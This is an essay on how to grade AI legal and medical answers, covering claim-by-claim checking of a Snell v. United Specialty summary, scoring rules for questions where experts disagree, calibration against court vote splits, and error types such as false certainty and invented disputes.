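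Imagine that a landscaper in Georgia asks a model about his own insurance and receives this answer:

In *Snell v. United Specialty* (2024), a judge asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it answered yes. The Eleventh Circuit held that the insurer had no duty to defend the landscaper.

| Claim | Step on the ladder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eleventh Circuit decided *Snell* in 2024 | Existence and date | True |
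| ChatGPT said yes | Quotation | True, though its words were "can be considered a part of landscaping" |
| The court held that the work was not landscaping | Holding | False |
| The insurer had no duty to defend Snell | Holding | True |
| It had no duty because the work was not landscaping | Holding | False |
| The Georgia landscaper's policy will not cover him | Application and conclusion | *Snell* does not establish this |

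Branch wrote that the court "need not resolve" whether the work was landscaping. The court assumed that the word was ambiguous, read it in Snell's favour, and still ruled against him. On his policy application, he had ticked "No" to a question about whether he did any "recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Under Alabama law the application counts as part of the policy, so he had disclaimed the work he was asking the insurer to cover.

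The false claim about landscaping would be easy to miss. Branch's opinion describes the trial court's conclusion that the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" did not include installing a trampoline. A program looking for support could match the claim to that description and attribute the trial court's view to the appeal court.

The fifth claim exists only if the person or program splitting the answer keeps the word "so". Without it, the list would include the true claim that the insurer had no duty but omit the false reason for it. The landscaper in Georgia needs the reason more than the result, because he would then know to check what he wrote on his application form.

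A grader can reject the last claim without knowing any Georgia law. The decision in *Snell* depended on Alabama's rule about applications and on Snell's own answer. The landscaper in Georgia may have ticked "Yes", or his insurer may not have asked. But to decide whether his policy covers him, a grader would need the policy and Georgia's cases.

### True claims that add up to a false impression

An answer can make the same mistake and still get a perfect score. A shorter answer might read, "Snell's policy covered only landscaping. The trial court found that installing the trampoline was not landscaping. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the judgment." All three sentences are true, but most readers would wrongly think the appeal court agreed that the installation was not landscaping.

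Human writers do this too. Insurance Journal's *Is Trampoline Job Landscape Work?* opens by asking whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping work that a landscaper's insurance covers. It then reports that AI programs suggest it is, but the judges "believe otherwise". The judges thought the insurance did not cover Snell, but they reached no view on whether the work was landscaping.

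Omissions are especially hard to catch because a method that checks each sentence can't check what the answer leaves out. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land without permission and cited a real case that discussed it, but omitted that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that case. The graders counted this as a hallucination, but they could catch the omission only because they had read the case.

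One remedy is for the grader to read the whole answer before checking anything and add to the list of claims what a client would take from it, such as "the Eleventh Circuit thinks trampolines are not landscaping". She then checks that claim along with the others. Two graders may write different claims, so this brings back some judgment, but other people can see what each grader wrote and challenge it.

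### Where checking ends

Saying what a court held requires interpretation, as *Snell* shows. In a published 2022 opinion, the Eleventh Circuit wrote that under Alabama law a court could not decide whether an insurer must pay damages before the underlying lawsuit ended. In *Snell*, it did exactly that. The court explained in a footnote that its earlier statement was not a holding, because it had not needed the statement to resolve the earlier case. In 2023, two graders could have read the 2022 opinion, found the statement there word for word, and still disagreed about whether "the Eleventh Circuit has held this" was true.

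There is also the question of how broadly to state the rule. Someone could summarise *Snell* in any of these ways:

- Snell's "No" on the form meant that this policy did not cover this trampoline.
- In Alabama, a business that denies doing a kind of work on its application has no cover for that work.
- An insurer can refuse a claim whenever the customer's application was inaccurate.

Nobody who has read the opinion would dispute the first statement. The second is a reasonable reading, though a lawyer might want to limit it to clear questions and plain answers. The third goes well beyond what the court decided. All three are statements of the holding, so a builder has to decide case by case whether such a statement is checkable or interpretive.

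Rewording a claim can also change whether it is checkable or interpretive. Newsom, a federal judge, thought the Alabama Supreme Court had probably misread the statute on insurance applications, partly because of a missing comma, but he accepted that its reading was binding. "The Alabama Supreme Court reads the statute to include every application" is a matter of record, while "The statute includes every application" is an interpretation he doubted. If a program shortens the first to the second when it splits an answer into claims, it turns a checkable claim into an interpretive one.

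The distinction between checkable and interpretive claims is a matter of degree, which a benchmark builder can measure by having several qualified readers independently grade the same claims against the same sources. If the readers almost always agree on a type of claim, the builder can treat that type as checkable. Claims that state the opposite of what a court held would probably pass this test, but claims about how far a rule extends to new facts often would not.

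Graders will usually find it easier to reject a claim high on the ladder than to confirm one. They can agree that *Snell* does not settle the Georgia landscaper's case while disagreeing about what would. A builder can therefore count clear errors at every step and exclude claims on which her graders disagree. She should publish a separate error rate for each step, along with the graders' rate of agreement. From a single rate, readers couldn't tell how often a tool that never invents cases misstates real ones.

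## Scoring when more than one answer is defensible

A builder who excludes every claim her graders disagree on leaves out the one the supplier cares about most, which is whether three weeks was enough notice. She can score such interpretive claims in several ways, or exclude them and say so. In the formulas below, *p* is the probability the model gives to "yes", and *s* is the share of experts who say "yes".

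| Method | Formula | What it rewards | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop contested questions | Correct answers to settled questions / settled questions | Knowing what experts agree on | Classify the questions that a favoured model fails as contested |
| Score against the majority | Answers that match the most common expert view / all questions | Predicting the usual view | Learn which side usually wins, and ignore the other side's arguments |
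| Accept any defensible answer | Answers within the defensible set / all questions | Avoiding answers that no competent expert would give | Pick a side at random, or lengthen the list of accepted answers |
| Score against the spread of opinion | Average of (*p* − *s*)², where lower is better | Knowing how far experts disagree | Give every question a middling probability |

The scoring rule can change the headline score a lot. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 70 are settled and 30 are contested. A model answers 63 of the settled questions correctly and gives the experts' majority answer on 15 of the contested ones. Its score is 90% if the test's builder drops the contested questions, 78% if she accepts only the majority answer, and 93% if she accepts either answer. Random guessing would also match the majority on about 15 of the 30 contested questions, so the model's answers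 to them may be no better than guesses.

### Scoring against the majority view

Many benchmarks implicitly score against the majority view because their gold labels come from a vote among annotators. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects experts' own scores. If 60% of experts hold the majority view on each question, another expert from the same group will agree with it about 60% of the time, so her expected accuracy is 60% however good she is. On a test of 100 such questions, she has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If 90% of experts agreed on each question, her chance would be 99%.

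When experts divide almost evenly between two answers, an expert can expect to score about the same as someone guessing at random. Adding an adjudicator to break ties does not solve the problem, because a different adjudicator might have chosen the other answer. Elangovan and colleagues suggest treating the adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion.

They compared this prediction with results on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each image for several findings, and three other radiologists took the test. The three matched the majority label 95% of the time when all five labellers agreed and 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

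Mixing images that labellers agreed on with images that split them can hide a large difference between people and models. In one task, radiologists and models had to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed findings and false alarms. Where the labellers agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the labellers split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the four models tested stayed at around 0.76. Someone who saw only the second group of images would conclude that the models were better than the radiologists.

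A model can also outscore every expert on this measure without being a better expert. When a seven-judge court decides a set of cases by four votes to three, its judges agree with the majority 57% of the time on average. A model that had learned to predict majorities could score 100%, even if it could not identify any of the cases as close.

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes comparing a model with several physicians and adjusting its score for how much they disagree with one another. In its tests on 360 medical dialogues, the physicians often differed more from each other than the models did from them. The adjustment stops a model from losing marks merely because the questions are contentious. But it cannot show whether the model understands a question that splits experts evenly between two answers, because random guesses would agree with the experts as often as they agree with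 one another.

### Accepting any defensible answer

Mik's suggestion to ask whether a legal answer is "feasible" amounts to accepting any answer in a defensible set. Luke Guerdan and colleagues formalize this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* as a "valid response set", which contains every response that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation of the question.

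Their example asks whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recall a slur from the Second World War. The set therefore contains both "yes" and "no". Guerdan and colleagues contrast two measures:

- Gold-label performance = the probability that the model's response is the gold label
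- True performance = the probability that the model's response is in the valid response set

An experiment on randomly generated data compared scoring against a single gold label with scoring against a set of acceptable answers. The gold label underestimated true performance, and the gap grew as the share of indeterminate questions rose. The direction of this result follows from the definitions. If the gold label is always in the set, any response that matches it passes both tests, so accepting more answers cannot lower the score. Because the data were random, the experiment doesn't show how much single gold labels have distorted real models' scores.

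Writing out a full set for every question takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues also offer two ways to estimate a range. In the 100-question example, the model's answers matched the majority label 78 times. If the builder knows only that about 30 questions are indeterminate, any of the 22 misses could be among them, so the true score is between 78% and 100%. If she also knows which 30 they are, she can count the seven misses on settled questions as real errors, and the highest possible score falls to 93%.

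That 93% includes 30 marks that the model was certain to get, because any answer passes on a yes-or-no question where both answers are defensible. A model could tell the supplier that three weeks was ample and the buyer that it was far too short, and get full marks both times.

The method works better when most possible answers are wrong. If the builder asks how many months' notice the supplier should have given, and competent lawyers would defend anything from three to six, "two weeks" and "five years" both fail. A guess is much less likely to pass than on a yes-or-no question.

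How the builder collects opinions also affects the set of acceptable answers, since an expert who must pick one answer cannot indicate the others she would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that requiring a single answer can make evaluations misleading.

A benchmark builder who accepts any answer from a set should call the result "defensible" rather than "true". If the question is whether a contract is valid, Dworkin would say that a set containing both "valid" and "invalid" must contain a wrong answer. Under supervaluation, an unqualified "valid" is not true if some admissible readings make the contract invalid.

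### A court that divides four to three

Suppose a court finds by four votes to three that a state violated an applicant's rights. Before the judgment, model A estimated the probability of a violation at 0.57 and model B estimated it at 0.95.

| Score (lower is better) | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error against the outcome | (1 − *p*)² | 0.185 | 0.0025 |
| Expected squared error against a randomly chosen judge's vote | *s*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *s*)*p*² | 0.245 | 0.388 |

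B scores much better than A against the outcome but worse against the votes. The second formula can be rewritten as (*p* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*). The last term depends only on how the judges voted. Here it is 4/7 × 3/7, or about 0.245, and no model can score below it. The ranking on votes therefore depends on how close each model's probability is to the vote share of 4/7, and A's is almost exactly that.

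The two scores measure different skills. If four of the seven judges always find a violation on facts like these and the other three never do, a forecaster who knew this would be nearly certain of the outcome. B's 0.95 would then be a sensible forecast. A's 0.57 would be a poor forecast but an accurate description of how the judges split.

A benchmark builder has to tell the model which quantity to estimate, such as the probability that a court will find a violation or the share of its judges who will. If she asks "How likely is the court to find a violation?" but scores the reply against the vote share, she may penalise a model for answering the question as worded.

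Scoring against the votes assumes that each judge's vote is an equally good answer and that there is nothing further for the model to get right. Someone who believes the case has a right answer would object that the state either violated the applicant's rights or did not, so at least three of the judges are mistaken. If the model's answer rests on the better argument, its high confidence is justified, but the second score would penalise it because some judges missed that argument.

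She would replace *s* in the formula with *c*, her own confidence that the majority is right. The expected error becomes *c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*². A scores better than B whenever *c* is below 0.76, which is halfway between 0.57 and 0.95.

How confident she should be depends on how reliable the judges are. Suppose she starts out thinking the two answers are equally likely, and each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right. Three votes on each side cancel out, leaving one vote for the majority's answer, so she should be 60% confident in that answer and prefer A. If each judge has an 80% chance of being right, she should be 80% confident and prefer B. So she may end up with the same ranking as someone who simply counts votes, but only because she thinks the judges are fallible.

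### Judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Developers often want a model to be calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the usual check does not work when "right" means "matches the majority".

One study used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It considered an ideal model that always gives the exact share of people who chose each answer. This model's first choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower because people disagree. Its calibration error on the usual measure, where 0 is perfect, was 0.25. An ordinary language model trained on the task for the study scored better, at 0.14. If the ideal model predicted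 a series of decisions, each made by four votes to three, it would give 57% every time, match the majority every time, and appear underconfident by 43 points.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities directly with the shares. Their measure, DistCE, adds up the absolute differences for all possible answers and halves the total. For a yes-or-no question, this is the distance between *p* and *s*. In the earlier example, A's DistCE is about 0.001 and B's is 0.379.

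Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, applied the measure to the European Court of Human Rights. They extracted the judges' votes from the published judgments in about 11,000 cases. Since one case can concern several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, this gave 17,604 case-article pairs. The judges were divided on only about 7% of the pairs, and in around 60% of the divided Chamber votes only one judge dissented.

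Xu and colleagues trained a small legal language model on older cases to predict violations and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. They tried two ways of improving its probabilities. One was to train it on the vote shares instead of the outcomes. The other was temperature scaling, which here pulled all of the trained model's probabilities towards 50%. The table shows DistCE multiplied by 100; lower is better.

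| Version of the model | Unanimous (1,463 pairs) | Split (112 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 25.1 | 41.0 | 26.2 |
| Trained on vote shares | 24.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 |
| Trained on outcomes, then flattened | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 |

Training on vote shares made little difference. Flattening the probabilities cut the error on split votes by almost a third, but it did so by making the model less certain about every case, without teaching it which cases divide judges. The error on unanimous votes rose by half, and Xu and colleagues do not count the change as an improvement. A benchmark of only contested questions would have ranked the flattened version first, so a builder who scores against the spread of opinion needs to include settled questions too.

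The overall average has the opposite weakness. So few of the votes are split that a model that knew every outcome and always stated it with complete certainty would have an average DistCE of 3 or less. That is far better than any version in the table, even though the model would not have identified any case on which the judges disagreed. Publishing separate scores for unanimous and split votes exposes both problems.

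With only seven votes per case, DistCE can also reward exaggeration. Suppose each judge independently has a 95% chance of finding a violation. The court will be unanimous about 70% of the time. A model that predicts 100% has an expected error of 0.05, while one that predicts the correct 95% has an expected error of 0.07. Baan and colleagues had 100 votes per item, which makes this problem much smaller. For small panels the squared distance, (*p* − *s*)², is safer, because predicting the true share gives a model its best expected score.

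The experiment's language model is tiny by 2026 standards, so its scores do not indicate how accurate current models are about judges. The weaknesses of the measures do not depend on model size.

### Uncertain diagnoses in dermatology

Doctors who diagnose a skin condition from a photograph often list several possibilities in order of likelihood. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies how to score a model against such lists when the doctors disagree, using a dataset that covers 419 conditions.

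They distinguish two sources of doubt. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling process, such as when a doctor is inexperienced or makes a mistake, and asking more or better doctors can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the limits of the photograph, so it remains however many doctors are asked. Similarly, polling more lawyers about the supplier's notice would give a better estimate of how lawyers are split, but it would not make them agree.

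Earlier work had turned the doctors' lists into a single gold label. It gave each doctor's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, added up the weights, and took the condition with the highest total. Stutz and colleagues replaced this total with a statistical model that generates 1,000 plausible versions of the doctors' combined opinion. The less one trusts the doctors, the more the versions differ. For each case they calculated:

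Adjusted accuracy = versions whose top condition is on the AI system's list / all versions

Six dermatologists examined one photograph, and their leading candidates were hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One AI system's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma. Another system listed both. If the gold label were hemangioma, the two systems would get the same mark. Under the adjusted measure, the first scored 0.7 and the second 1.0, or 0.52 and 0.99 with a different statistical model for combining the dermatologists' opinions.

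The top condition was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable versions of the key. The ranking of the four systems tested also changed when Stutz and colleagues required them to match the top two or three conditions instead of only the first. If two legal models are three points apart on contested questions, the difference may similarly come from how the builder combined her experts' opinions.

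Majority labels can also make a model's list of possibilities too short. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) describes a method for producing lists long enough to include the experts' own labels a chosen share of the time. When the method relied on majority labels, it fell short of a 72% target by 10% on average.

A biopsy can often show whether a patient had melanoma, so a benchmark builder can score answers against the opinions of six dermatologists until the result arrives, and then against the result. The biopsy could show that all six were wrong. The legal question of what counts as reasonable notice has no comparable test, because even a later court ruling would not prove what the right answer had been.

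### Whose opinions should define the spread

A vote share describes only the people who voted. If the seven judges in the example are a random sample of a larger group and vote independently, a four-to-three vote is compatible with anything from about 25% to 84% of that group finding a violation. The builder also has to decide which group to measure, because judges, practising lawyers and law students may divide differently.

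In *Judge AI*, for example, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

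Some judges in the experiment received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The experiment also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the court. His character had little or no legal relevance, but the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man. The precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions.

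Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The model tended to follow the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. Law students in an earlier repeat of the experiment behaved in much the same way.

The contrast was greatest when the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, for a *p* of 1. How well that answer scores depends on who sets the answer key.

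| Source of the key | Share in favour of upholding the conviction | Squared distance from GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | About 40% | 0.36 |
| Law students | About 91% | 0.01 |
| The precedent | 100%, if the court should follow it | 0 |

GPT-4o would be marked wrong every time if the answer key were the judges' majority view, and right every time if it were the students'. The precedent does not settle which answer is correct either, because it was not binding.

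GPT-4o was also poor at describing the judges' opinions. When Posner and Saran asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, its estimate was 18 in three of the versions and 17 in the fourth. In the version shown in the table, the real judges' rate corresponds to about 10 of 25. The model may have relied on the fact that most appeals fail. The judges' rates are also rough estimates, because only 31 judges were spread over the four versions.

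Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of those runs the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. On average, GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was about 60 points. The newer model would therefore score much lower on a benchmark that used these judges' votes as its answer key.

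The result may extend beyond war crimes. In a second experiment, which Posner and Saran summarise in a note, 61 judges decided which US state's law governed the damages after a car accident. Neither the applicable legal rule nor sympathy for the parties had a clear effect on the judges' decisions, while most of the models followed the rule.

Posner and Saran concede that there is "no objective standard" for deciding whether the model or the judges did better. They nevertheless take the model's similarity to students as a sign that it was the worse judge, since few people would prefer a student to an experienced judge. That inference is weak, because experienced judges could be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's remorse.

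Judges' votes are the right answer key for forecasts of what a court will do. As Leiter's distinction implies, they are a doubtful key for questions about what the law supports, because sympathy and politics can also affect how judges vote. Xu and colleagues found that judges at the European Court of Human Rights were slightly more divided when the state accused of a violation ranked high on a democracy index. To find out what the law supports, a builder could ask specialists for written opinions and check that the reasons given are legal.

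The evaluator should name the group of experts she scored against when she reports the result. A buyer learns much more from "agreement with 40 English commercial lawyers" than from "accuracy", and a buyer in Texas can see that the figure may not apply to her.

### When to drop contested questions

Dropping contested questions is legitimate when the builder wants to measure only knowledge of settled matters and says so. SimpleQA does this for short facts. A publisher might do it to check whether a model knows current filing deadlines. The builder should classify the questions before she sees any model's answers, or she may be tempted to call a question contested because her favourite model got it wrong. She should also publish how many questions she dropped and why.

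The resulting score is not valid evidence about legal advice in general. In the 100-question example, a score of 90% means that the model was right on 90% of the 70 questions on which experts agree. It does not measure the model's accuracy on the other 30. If most of a law firm's questions are contested, the score covers only a minority of the firm's work. Guerdan and colleagues add that for some tasks, such as deciding whether a message is harmful, disagreement is so common that removing every ambiguous item is unworkable.

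Models often get contested questions wrong, so dropping those questions tends to raise scores. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined close-up images of skin that both image classifiers and dermatologists had consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.08 on these images and 0.61 on a comparison set. A benchmark builder who kept only the images on which dermatologists agreed would remove many of the classifiers' failures.

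A filter can also make a test harder unintentionally. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had considered clear enough to grade, but could use only the 78 whose published labels allowed the researchers to work out which dermatologist had said what. Those 78 were more contested than the 240 excluded cases, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists. Scores on the smaller set may therefore understate how the models would do on all 318.

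A score is especially hard to interpret when both the answer key and the questions change. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who read medical images without AI help scored 60.4% against the original labels on 50 images, and about 79% against an independent radiologist standard on only 27 of those images. The apparent benefit of AI help also became smaller and less consistent. Some of the 19-point rise may come from better labels and some from dropping 23 images. Scoring the remaining 27 images against the original labels too would separate the two effects.

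Elangovan and colleagues recommend keeping the contested questions and reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. For the 100-question test, the builder could report that the model got 63 of 70 settled questions right and chose the majority answer on 15 of 30 contested ones. The builder could also report the model's average squared distance from the experts' vote shares. A buyer could then see that the model matched the majority on contested questions no more often than a coin flip would, which a single score of 78%, 90% or 93% would not show.

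## Grading how an answer describes a dispute

A model that matches the majority of experts no more often than a coin flip would may still describe their disagreement accurately. "Four appeal courts accept this argument and one rejects it" is a claim about the dispute because it states who holds which view. It is true or false whether or not the underlying question has a right answer, and a grader can usually check it by reading the courts' decisions. A builder can therefore test truthfulness on questions without a gold label.

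### Five errors and the evidence for each

| Error | What the answer does | What a grader needs to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| False certainty | Presents a contested question as settled | One competent, current authority on the other side |
| False balance | Gives a position with little or no competent support the same standing as the main ones | Evidence of how weak the support is, such as a reversal on appeal |
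| Omitted position | Describes the dispute but leaves out a position that competent experts hold | An authority for the missing position |
| Invented dispute | Presents a settled question as contested | Independent agreement among specialists, and a search that finds no conflict |
| Wrong weights | Misstates how much support a position has | A dated count of the courts or experts on each side |

Some of these errors are much easier to prove than others. A single current decision on the other side proves false certainty, but to prove an invented dispute the grader must show that nobody competent disagrees. If she relies on a quick search, she will catch overconfident models and miss those that hedge too much. It helps to include questions that she has already sorted as settled, with the evidence on file, and to report two rates:

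- False-certainty rate = contested questions presented as settled / all contested questions
- Invented-dispute rate = settled questions presented as contested / all settled questions

On a test with 70 settled and 30 contested questions, a model that calls every question contested has a false-certainty rate of 0% and an invented-dispute rate of 100%. If all the questions were contested, the same model would look perfect.

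The builder has to choose what the weights count. "Most courts" can be true when "most judges" is false, and a single Supreme Court decision outweighs any number of appeal court decisions. Weights also measure support, not correctness, so a grader who marks an answer down for siding with the minority is again scoring against the majority view.

### Two answers about one conflict between courts

Suppose a US federal statute forbids a company to raise a subscription price unless it sends the customer "written notice" at least 30 days beforehand. A company with customers in every state asks whether a text message counts. The statute and the decisions are invented, but the conflict has a realistic shape. Six appeal courts have ruled:

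- Four accept a text message.
- One requires paper.
- One accepts a text message only if the customer has agreed to receive notices that way.

Nobody disputes the 30 days. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether a notice on the company's website is enough. One trial court held that it was, but an appeal court reversed that decision and no other court has followed it.

Answer A reads: "Yes, a text message is written notice under federal law. Courts disagree about how far in advance you must send it, so allow plenty of time."

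Answer B reads: "The appeal courts are evenly split. Some accept a text message, because the customer can save it, and some insist on paper. Another view is that posting the new price on your website is enough."

| Answer | Claim or omission | Record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A text message counts under federal law | Two of the six courts disagree, one of them only in part | False certainty |
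| A | Courts disagree about the deadline | The statute says 30 days, and nobody disputes it | Invented dispute |
| B | The courts are evenly split | Four, one and one | Wrong weights |
| B | No mention of the customer's agreement | One court requires it | Omitted position |
| B | A notice on the website may be enough | The only decision in favour did not survive an appeal | False balance |

The grader should record each fault once. Answer A also leaves out two positions, but this omission is part of its false certainty, so counting it separately would penalise the answer twice.

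A grader who rewards a cautious tone would prefer Answer B. But a company that followed its last sentence would be relying on a position that no standing decision supports. A company that followed Answer A and allowed the full 30 days would at least stay within the law in four of the six regions. The number of errors in an answer is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do, and a builder should report each type of error separately.

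The grades also depend on the question. If all the company's customers lived in the region whose court requires paper, that court's ruling would settle the answer, at least for now. A reply that began with the four courts on the other side would then mislead the company, even if it gave the correct number of courts on each side.

### "I don't know", "experts disagree" and "the law leaves this open"

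Models often use these three statements as if they were interchangeable ways of hedging, but they are about different things.

| Statement | What it describes | Evidence that would justify it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The speaker's knowledge | A search that fails to find the statute or the cases | A conflict that the speaker has found and understood |
| "Experts disagree" | What competent people think | Specialists or courts that take different sides on the same question, with the same place, date and facts | Two conflicting web pages, one of which predates a change in the law |
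| "The law leaves this open" | The law itself | A statute that gives the judge a choice, or an argument that the legal reasons do not favour either side | Disagreement alone |

For the text messages, "experts disagree" is true and easy to prove. "I don't know" would be the right reply from a model that had found only two of the six decisions and could not tell whether there were more, but not from one that had just read all six.

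"The law leaves this open" can mean that no court with authority has decided the question, which a grader can look up. It can also mean that the law supplies no single answer, which a follower of Dworkin would dispute. A grader can accept the sentence in the first sense and treat the second as an interpretive claim that the model must support with an argument. A model can avoid the ambiguity by writing "The Supreme Court has not decided this."

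### Three kinds of output for a treaty question

Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga (2026), in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, build a similar distinction into the design of a legal AI system. They want it to give a definite answer when the law clearly supports one, give a structured account of the competing obligations when treaties conflict, and acknowledge when its answer may be incomplete. They call the ability to report that the law does not settle a question "formal irresolution". They consider it an ethical requirement because small island states and Indigenous communities often lack the lawyers to notice when a confident answer reflects only one of several readings of the law.

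The example involves the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Nagoya Protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, and a newer agreement on marine life beyond any state's jurisdiction. A research group collects genetic material from the sea, both inside and beyond a coastal state's zone, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. The group publishes the genetic sequences, and a company later uses them to develop a product.

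| Output | In the example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answer | The newer agreement requires states to notify a central clearing house before the collection | Another provision that limits the duty |
| Competing obligations | The Nagoya Protocol requires sharing benefits with the community but does not reach knowledge about resources beyond national jurisdiction. The newer agreement covers that area without saying how its rules fit with the Protocol's | A provision or an accepted principle that settles how the treaties fit together |
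| Acknowledgement of incompleteness | The system may have missed relevant provisions | Little, so it tells the reader nothing if it accompanies every answer |

Nanda and colleagues argue that this kind of indeterminacy "is not a gap in the model's knowledge" that better training data could close. The treaties themselves are indeterminate, so a system that reports ordinary uncertainty misleads the reader about the source of the problem. Nanda and colleagues are right to distinguish the two. A lawyer who has read every case on reasonable notice and found the law unsettled should say that it is unsettled instead of saying "I don't know."

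The experiment measures how well language models search, not whether these treaties are indeterminate. Four models had to find the provisions relevant to 15 legal questions in a database of 377 provisions. The best model had a precision of 0.77, meaning that 77% of the provisions it picked were relevant, and a recall of 0.53, meaning that it found 53% of the relevant ones. Even if a model found every relevant provision, the treaties might either conflict or fit together. To test whether they are indeterminate, someone would have to give specialists all the relevant provisions and see whether they still disagreed, and even that would show only that the question was contested.

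The recall figure is more of a problem for the definite answers, because the system gives one when it finds no competing provision, and the best model missed nearly half of the relevant provisions. The misses were concentrated among conditional duties scattered across the treaties, which are the provisions most likely to create a conflict. The system could therefore easily produce the false certainty it was designed to avoid. As a partial remedy, Nanda and colleagues suggest that the system check whether it has also retrieved the articles that a provision cites, and flag any that are missing. Readers can act on a specific flag more easily than on a general disclaimer.

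### When a model settles an ambiguity without saying so

False certainty often begins with an ambiguous word. In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", which a new law had banned. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no answer hides that. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model picking one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would normally argue about what the term means. The paper identifies nine possible harms at three levels.

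| Level | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | People stop weighing interpretations themselves | A museum chatbot tells visitors what a painting means |
| Process | Learners lose the skill of interpreting | A tutoring chatbot gives a symbol in *The Great Gatsby* one fixed meaning |
| Process | Authority over meaning moves to AI companies | Judges ask models for the ordinary meaning of a legal term |
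| Output | The user does not see the other readings, or that the case is borderline | A model offers one definition of "privacy" |
| Output | A value judgment passes for a neutral fact | A model names the "most qualified" job candidate |
| Ecosystem | An early choice becomes the default | A model's labels for "toxic" posts become the ground truth in a dataset |
| Ecosystem | All models settle a term in the same way | Models name the same few "prominent figures" in many languages |
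| Ecosystem | A shared word stops working | Two users receive different meanings of "equality" and talk past each other |
| Ecosystem | People become less able to tolerate ambiguity | Users get into the habit of asking a model to decide |

People and institutions also routinely settle ambiguities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from them because so many people ask the same few systems, users tend to treat the reply as final, and nobody can appeal it as they could a court's interpretation. They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful.

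The taxonomy is conceptual and supported by examples, and it does not estimate how common the harms are. A grader who sees only one answer can check for just the two output-level harms, missing readings and hidden value judgments. She can grade a missing reading as an omitted position, or as false certainty if the answer presents its own reading as the only one. To catch a hidden value judgment, she can check whether the answer states the standard it used. "The most qualified candidate, if you care most about experience" passes because the employer can see the standard and change it. The other seven harms would show up only in studies of many users or many models.

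Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what benefits humanity. He and colleagues wanted to reduce the disagreement by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that the principle leaves room for reasonable people to differ. They may be right, but some of the disagreement may have come from models misreading the scenario.

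Some lawyers want to make providers responsible for this kind of failing. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) introduce the term "careless speech" for output that appears authoritative but lacks appropriate care for the truth. Their definition includes factual errors, but an answer made up entirely of true sentences can also be careless if it relies on a single school of thought in a well-established debate, omits vital context, or gives no sign of uncertainty.

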